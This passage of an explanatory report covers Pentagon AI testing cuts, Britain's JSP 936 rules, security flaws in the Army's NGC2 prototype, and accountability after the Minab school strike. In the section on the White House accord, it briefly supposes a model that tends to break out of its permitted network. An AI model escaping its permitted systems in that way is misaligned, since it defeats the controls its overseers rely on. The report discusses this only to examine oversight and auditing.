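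In May 2025 Hegseth cut DOT&E from 94 staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, as quoted by Military Times (2025). The Pentagon also ended all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre it funds, was doing for DOT&E, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

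Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might reduce the quality of DOT&E's second opinions but might not affect safety, since the services still run the tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts before the cut, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. By then the cyber team had nine of its original ten posts, but the land warfare team had only five of its original 19. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, which GAO attributes to several factors.

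In May 2026, the Pentagon had still not submitted an overdue report that Congress had ordered on how the reorganisation affected testing, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. One of the fast-track purchasing routes falls outside DOT&E's formal mandate, and GAO asked whether Congress should extend the mandate to cover it.

Even at full strength, DOT&E would probably not have examined most of the AI tools on GenAI.mil. The law requires it to oversee programmes above certain cost thresholds and any others that it or the secretary designates. A prototype agreement with a ceiling of $200 million is probably too small to qualify automatically. The offices that buy and use these tools therefore have to do much of the checking, while also meeting Hegseth's deadlines.

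In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles reportedly still apply, but GAO's October report showed that some projects' requirements do not match the guidelines. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can also waive some of the testing.

Hegseth is right that testing can delay a programme. According to GAO, Pentagon programmes have named problems found during tests as one cause of their delays. But the faults existed before the tests. GAO proposes involving testers earlier, so that they can help with the design instead of reacting to a finished product. This would need more testers at the start of a programme, which is difficult to provide after a staff cut.

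### Britain's directive on dependable AI

Britain has more detailed public rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets requirements for AI from planning to disposal. Unlike the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, it covers decision-support software and language models used in personnel work. It excludes ordinary office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, if their output carries little risk.

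Teams must define the conditions in which the AI will work and set performance targets for those conditions. They must show that it meets the targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. A separate team checks the system on data that the developers have not used. Testers must include unusual cases and show that the AI behaves safely when conditions differ from those it was designed for. For the vehicle detector, this could mean testing it on images of snow and confirming that it reports low confidence instead of marking dark rocks as tanks.

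The ministry requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, because a model that learns something new can get worse at something it did well before. Staff must then monitor the system's performance in use. If its behaviour falls outside acceptable limits, they must take it out of service until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

Approval depends on the ethical risk that remains after safeguards, which is given one of five ratings. Projects with either of the two highest ratings go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to a minister. The ministry expects that for some applications nobody will be able to produce good enough evidence, and in those cases "AI must not be adopted".

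The ministry requires as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds, and accepts that its teams may have to gather missing evidence themselves. For a product like Palantir's, those teams would need a lot of information from the company.

It is hard to tell how far the ministry follows these rules. In its cover note, the ministry calls them an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess the added risk. The ministry publishes no list of systems that comply. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the duty to keep monitoring a model has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. This gap is serious because a supplier may not pay for months of monitoring that its contract does not mention.

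### A worked case: the Army's battlefield network

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) system is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders so that everyone sees the same picture of the battlefield. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril, which makes drones and military software, a $100 million agreement to build a prototype. Anduril's partners included Palantir, Microsoft and four smaller firms, according to Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*. Eight weeks after the award, Anduril announced that the prototype was working in a battlefield test.

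On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Reuters obtained the memo and reported on it in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), carried by BNN Bloomberg. Chiulli had found three main problems.

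- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance.
- The system kept no log of what users did, so nobody could have traced a leak.
- It ran applications from other companies that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

An enemy who got into the NGC2 prototype could therefore have stayed there unnoticed. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes Chiulli describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process".

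These were security flaws, not errors by an AI model, but they would undermine any claim about a model's accuracy. Even a perfect model will give dangerous advice if an intruder can change the position of a friendly unit in the data.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said the problems were a normal part of development that it had already dealt with. Palantir said Chiulli had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. Both companies may be right, but one secure component does not make the whole system secure if the application beside it has 200 possible flaws and every user can open everything. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, said the memo had helped the Army rank and reduce the weaknesses.

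Collins (2025) reports that the Army has announced it resolved the risks. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary by Particle News, is more cautious, reporting that Garciga said most problems took days or weeks to solve and one application still needed work. No independent retest of the faults in the memo appears to be public, so outsiders have to rely on the Army's and Anduril's accounts of what they fixed.

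The Army's procedures had improved by the summer of 2026. Officials told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it joins the system, and that scanning continues afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and cut it off automatically, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands one of the test divisions, argued against leaving security checks until the end because, with more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, taking everything apart to scan it "would take forever".

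Checking a system during development lets engineers fix a fault before other parts depend on it, but it does not replace a test of the complete system. The Army's testers evaluated an exercise in January and February 2026 and judged the communications links resilient, although the exercise had not stressed them fully. They left tests under simulated enemy disruption, and a review of the system's vulnerabilities, for later events, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026).

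In June, before the division's test in combat-like conditions, the Army chose Anduril to provide the system's common data layer. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the work is part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. During the July test in the Mojave Desert, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. The heat also caused problems with some hardware. Ellis called the system "ready but not done".

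The next unit, I Corps, was due to receive its first applications in September. The Army official in charge of the programme expects new units to have less preparation time than the two test divisions had, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*. The test results may therefore overstate how well the system will work for new units, because practised users can work around faults that would confuse inexperienced ones.

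Anduril's own evidence for the prototype included an exercise in which soldiers used it to fire 26 live howitzer missions. They fired within seconds, while a crew with older equipment struggled with delays. This is useful evidence of speed, but even 26 perfect missions would show only that the failure rate was below about 11 per cent.

### Can a commercial model be a safety-critical part?

Heidy Khlaaf and her colleagues at the AI Now Institute argue that commercial models lack the traceability of safety-critical systems, those whose failure can kill. Engineers can follow each requirement of a traceable system to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it. If an aircraft's brakes must release when a wheel locks, engineers can point to the code that releases them. A language model has no such code for a requirement like "always report the informant's doubts". Its behaviour comes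 from billions of numbers set during training, and the military often does not know what data a commercial model was trained on.

The British ministry accepts much of this criticism. It writes in JSP 936 that traceability is often lost in machine learning, which makes it hard to ensure that the software meets its requirements. It argues that performance matters more than explaining each decision, and that thorough testing can measure performance.

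That answer works only when a moderate failure rate is acceptable. Civil aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and proving that by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers therefore depend on traceable design as well as tests. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model, so Khlaaf's criticism is convincing for any use in which one rare error could kill many people and no one would have time to catch it. It matters much less for a summary that an analyst checks against the original.

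The main reply is that delay also has risks. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that the biggest danger to national security is "not moving fast enough". Zach Kramer of Anduril told reporters that his company was improving NGC2 in steps rather than waiting for "some sort of perfect system", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* (2025). Soldiers may die in combat because their old radios fail while the replacement is still being tested.

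Under JSP 936, a team may argue that AI is acceptable if its risk is no greater than that of the people or equipment it replaces. For example, if one in 500 routes chosen by planners sends a lorry over a bridge that is too weak, software that makes this mistake on one in 1,000 routes would be an improvement. To test this, the team needs to know the planners' error rate, but militaries seldom record such figures.

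The argument from delay is much weaker for Hegseth's 30-day rule. Once a command has an approved model, it can keep using that model while testers examine the next one. Waiting another month usually means only that the command uses a slightly older model for longer, though the delay matters more if the new model fixes a dangerous fault.

### Will the White House accord's auditors check military versions?

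Khlaaf has called for independent assessors, as the AI Now Institute notes. A voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026 partly meets that call. Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

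The milestones announced by the White House do not mention military versions of AI models. An auditor could examine a company's public model without ever seeing the version on a classified network, which may have different training, filters and access to data. Examining that version would require security clearances and the Pentagon's permission, and unless the Pentagon arranges this, the audits will probably cover only the public models.

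Audits of public models could still be useful to the military. The companies promised controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". If an auditor found that a public model tended to break out of its permitted network, the Pentagon would have good reason to suspect the same of a military version built on it. But the audit would not measure how often the model misidentifies a vehicle or leaves a warning out of an intelligence summary.

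The accord also leaves out four of the eight firms in the Pentagon's May announcement: Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, none of which were at the meeting. Reflection's absence matters most for model testing because it develops its own models. Anthropic will have an auditor, even though the Pentagon has excluded its products.

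## Who answers when something goes wrong?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Iranian state media gave higher figures.

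The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran. But weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel has, and American investigators had concluded by 11 March that US forces carried out the attack, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

### How a school became a target

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls between the two and separate entrances, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and painted play markings. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database therefore still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

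Most of this comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. Many outlets have repeated it without independently confirming it. Three people told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings on the Pentagon's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency" (reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the Americans had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it properly. These accounts are compatible, since the old listing could have made the building look like a valid target and the tip about the commander could have made striking it seem urgent.

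The mission also concluded that the Americans had aimed the missiles at the building they hit, not at the neighbouring base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published its own report on the Iran school strike. Its investigators' findings reached Central Command in April. An official told CNN, in an article carried by KEYT, that the later delay came from the need to look further into failures going back years. The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that Hegseth's advisers told colleagues in October they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

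### What part did AI play?

Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes of the Minab school strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. Planners had used Maven to do much of the target preparation in minutes instead of hours, and some at Central Command expected it to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

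There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Maven would have needed the analyst's notes or a recent picture, and a function that compared them with the listing, to detect the contradiction. It isn't publicly known whether it had any of these.

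CNN and Bloomberg describe the human error slightly differently. Staff may have dismissed warnings, in which case the software had partly worked, or they may have misunderstood what it does and relied on a check it never made. Both may have happened, because software that flags an old file is much simpler to build than software that recognises a playground.

There is even less evidence about language models. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether any AI model was to blame, and that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. No published finding connects Claude to this target, and Amodei has said he does not know whether there is a connection.

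Armed forces made the same kind of mistake before they had such software. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had the wrong address for a Yugoslav supply office and their databases did not show the embassy's new one. The error in Minab probably did not originate with AI either. AI most likely contributed by speeding up the work, since staff who prepare more than 1,000 targets for a single day have little time to question any one of them. The most useful missing facts are how long anyone looked at this target, who approved it, and whether the warnings CNN described appeared on that person's screen.

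### The officer and the commander

Under the law of war, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States never ratified the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that contains this rule, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, also requires commanders to presume that a building is civilian unless the information they have indicates otherwise. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions in Minab, and called for a war crimes investigation.

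Whether an officer who breaks this duty has committed a war crime depends on what the officer knew and intended. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and most lawyers think that recklessness, meaning knowingly taking a serious risk, is not enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, did accept recklessness.

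The UN mission on Iran concluded that the Americans struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" this, whereas a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt against a particular person. An officer who sincerely took the school for a barracks did not intend to attack children. One who dismissed a warning that the file was out of date is in a much worse position, so the warnings may matter more in law than Maven's recommendations.

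A court-martial can convict an American service member of dereliction of duty or negligent homicide for simple carelessness, without proof of intent. But such trials over air strikes are very rare. After an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none of them. The general in charge said the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

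A commander is guilty of a crime if he orders one. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, he is also guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and did not try to prevent or punish them. Outside criminal law, the military can remove or reprimand a commander for almost any serious failure in his unit.

The type of inquiry affects whether anyone is held responsible. Army investigators examining an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March set out to establish facts, not wrongdoing, and recommended no discipline. An official said in the Associated Press' *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* that looking for misconduct would have required a different approach. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, has asked Congress for an outside investigation. If the Minab inquiry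 has the same purpose as the Army's, it could detail every mistake without holding anyone responsible.

### The state

A state can be held to account without proof of intent. Under a Hague convention of 1907, which the United States has ratified, a country is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. This applies whether the fault lay with an analyst, a commander or a piece of software.

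It is hard to find a court that could hear a case. The International Court of Justice can rule on a dispute between two countries only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, and neither the United States nor Iran is a member, although Iran could accept its jurisdiction for this war. Lawsuits by bereaved families would almost certainly fail in American courts, because the government has kept its immunity from claims over the combat activities of its forces in wartime.

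A negotiated payment is more realistic. In 1996, almost eight years after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability. Congress also lets the Pentagon make voluntary payments to civilians harmed by its operations.

### Palantir and the model developers

An integrator's duties come mainly from its contract. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality, but said users can come to expect more from a system than the contract provides for.

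After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. These functions have already found some anomalies, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. This is an improvement, but it also makes it easier for officers to assume that the software has already checked the target. If the functions fail to flag another school, Palantir will find it harder to argue that nobody should have relied on them, whatever the contract's terms.

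A contract governs only what Palantir and the Pentagon owe each other. People outside it would have to sue for negligence or a defective product, and American law protects military suppliers from many such claims. The main precedent concerns a Marine co-pilot, David Boyle, who drowned in 1983 when his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

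- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that the government should be free to make its own trade-offs in designing equipment, and that suppliers who could be sued over those designs would pass the cost on to the government. This reasoning applies better to a helicopter hatch than to a language model, because the Pentagon did not specify how Claude or ChatGPT should weigh two conflicting reports, and probably could not have. A developer that sells much the same model to the public would therefore struggle to meet the first condition.

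The third condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose known dangers, because they lose the protection if they hide one. But it covers only dangers they actually know about, so a firm that does less testing will have fewer dangers to disclose.

A developer that fell outside *Boyle* could still rely on the immunity for combat. Families of the *Vincennes* victims sued both the government and the companies that had built the ship's air defence system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to those against whom force is directed in war. Other courts need not follow that ruling, and the protection is weaker for a company that disobeyed the military's instructions. Still, a family from Minab would have little chance of winning damages from Palantir or any developer.

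Criminal liability is even less likely. To be liable for helping to commit a war crime, a person must at least know that the help will contribute to one, and a developer that cannot see how the military uses its model on a classified network does not know this. Engineers working at a military headquarters could know more. Civilians who accompany the armed forces in the field during a war can also be court-martialed, and some of the staff that OpenAI has agreed to send to the combatant commands might fall into this category.

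### The legal review of new weapons

Before a country adopts a new weapon, lawyers are supposed to check that its use would be lawful. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to do this, and the Pentagon's own rules have required it since 1974. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim it at a particular target.

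Members must review any new "means or method of warfare". A Tomahawk passes easily because it hits the chosen building, as the missiles at Minab did. Maven is a harder case because lawyers disagree about whether the requirement covers software that only recommends targets. A review of Maven would look at its normal and expected use, and would probably miss one wrong record among many thousands.

A review could still be useful if the lawyers asked practical questions about the software. For example, they could refuse approval unless the screen showed the date of the newest photograph of each target. Hegseth dismissed the Army's and the Air Force's most senior lawyers in February 2025, which may make their successors less willing to delay a system he wants quickly.

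### Does AI leave a gap in responsibility?

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon. The programmer could not have foreseen what the machine would learn to do, the commander did not choose the target, and the machine cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone is accountable for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

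With a system like Maven, a person approves the target, so there is always somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb a crash, because the operator takes the blame for a system he had little control over.

The usual reply is that command responsibility already covers these cases. People decide to deploy machines, and commanders have always answered for weapons that sometimes fail. A commander who deploys a system he does not understand, or gives his staff too little time to check its output, has made a decision that others can judge.

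To test both arguments, suppose that software identifies a warehouse as an arms store and proposes a strike, which a captain approves. The building is actually a bakery, and the strike kills 12 people. Who is responsible depends on what the captain could see before approving it.

| What the captain saw | Captain | Commander | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph from the day before showing weapons; the bakers moved in that morning | No fault | No fault | Probably no violation |
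| A file six years old with no date on the screen, and 90 seconds to decide | Probably no crime | Possible dereliction, for setting that pace | Violation, if a better check was feasible |
| The same file with a warning about its age, which the captain dismissed | Possible dereliction or negligent homicide; a war crime only if the court accepts recklessness | Possible dereliction; more if he knew that officers routinely ignored warnings | Violation |
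| A recent photograph of people buying bread | War crime | Also guilty if he knew or should have known of such attacks and did nothing | Violation |

Sparrow's worry applies most strongly to the case in the second row, where 12 people are dead and nobody has committed a war crime. Command responsibility in the strict sense does not apply there, because it makes a commander guilty of failing to deal with his subordinates' crimes, and the captain committed none and software cannot commit one. Those who say the doctrine covers the case usually mean a commander's general duty to run his unit properly. That duty does apply, but the likely penalty for breaching it is a reprimand.

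The same gap would exist if the captain had used a paper file. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and no one stood trial. AI can make cases in the second row more common, because it lets a headquarters approve more targets with less time for each. But displaying the age of the evidence on screen is an inexpensive change that can move such cases to the third row, because an officer can no longer claim not to have known how old the evidence was, provided that somebody keeps a record of what the screen displayed.

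### Outside oversight

Congress has the strongest powers over the Pentagon, but it has not yet used them to publish the findings on the Minab strike. On 8 October more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth with questions about civilian casualties in Iran. The House committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon hand over the final report on the strike within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also includes a measure meant to force its release. In mid-October negotiators were still working on a joint text.

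Under the House wording, the Pentagon could postpone the deadline for as long as it likes if the 30 days start only when it declares the report complete. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months, yet the Pentagon's official position in October was that the investigation was still going on. The clause also sends the report to a committee, which might receive it in classified form.

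The rest of the legislation on military AI would have done little about Minab. In the defence act for 2026, Congress required notice of waivers from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and ordered a team to assess AI models. The Senate's proposals for 2027 on supervising autonomous weapons would not apply, because a person approved the target there. On surveillance, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, which would have stopped agencies from buying Americans' location data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

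Civilian-harm staff are the Pentagon's main internal check before a strike. They map where civilians live and work, and suggest ways to attack that put them at less risk. Hegseth's Pentagon cut these teams, and none of their members reviewed the Minab site, officials told Bloomberg. A specialist looking for schools would have had a good chance of noticing a football pitch beside the building, but even a full team might have missed it among more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

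In September Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. One article links the school strike to these cuts, the dismissal of senior military lawyers and an attempt to repeal civilian-protection rules that Congress had made law. The accusation comes from a political opponent, but Congress did write a centre for civilian protection into law in the defence act for 2023. Central Command says it is working to reduce civilian harm, and it held a symposium on the subject in October.

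**Inspectors general** can demand documents and question staff, but their independence is limited. The secretary of defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining sensitive operations, although Congress must be told, and Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025. Inspectors may also find no one to blame. After an American drone killed ten Afghan civilians, including seven children, in Kabul in August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general found serious mistakes but no violation of the law, and nobody was punished.

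Freedom-of-information suits are slow, but they can uncover patterns that a single inquiry would miss. In 2021, after years of requests and lawsuits, The New York Times published more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. None included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. The Intercept's suit over the AI contracts has not yet revealed whether OpenAI or the Pentagon has to report a serious error to anyone.

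### The records an investigator would need

To find out whether software contributed to a wrong strike, an investigator has to reconstruct what the officer saw, which takes more than a photograph of the crater and the officer's memory.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model and its settings | Whether a recent update caused the error |
| Prompt, including standing instructions | Whether someone asked a leading question |
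| Full output, as displayed | What the officer was told, and how confidently |
| Source data and the date of each item | Whether the error was already in the intelligence |
| Warnings shown and dismissed | Whether the officer knew of the risk |
| Times of opening and approval | How long the check took |
| Names of those who approved | Who has to explain the decision |

No public American rule appears to require the military to keep all the records of how AI contributed to a targeting decision, such as prompts and model versions. The Federal Records Act obliges agencies to preserve adequate documentation of their decisions, and officials may not destroy records without authority. A prompt that led to a strike probably counts as a record, but the act does not mention prompts or model versions, and an agency could treat them as temporary working material. The Senate's proposed record-keeping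 rule for autonomous weapons would not cover systems like Maven. The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logs in high-risk civilian systems, but it exempts military ones.

Storing such records would cost very little compared with a single Tomahawk missile, but keeping them has drawbacks. A complete log of targeting decisions would be extremely valuable to an enemy who stole it. Officers might also avoid asking the software awkward questions if they expected a prosecutor to read them. Those are reasons to guard the logs closely and restrict who may open them.

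An investigator who wants to know whether a model would make the same mistake again needs a working copy of it. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude, so if Claude did handle any of the intelligence on Minab, an investigator could test it only if someone kept the February version, along with the prompt and data it received.
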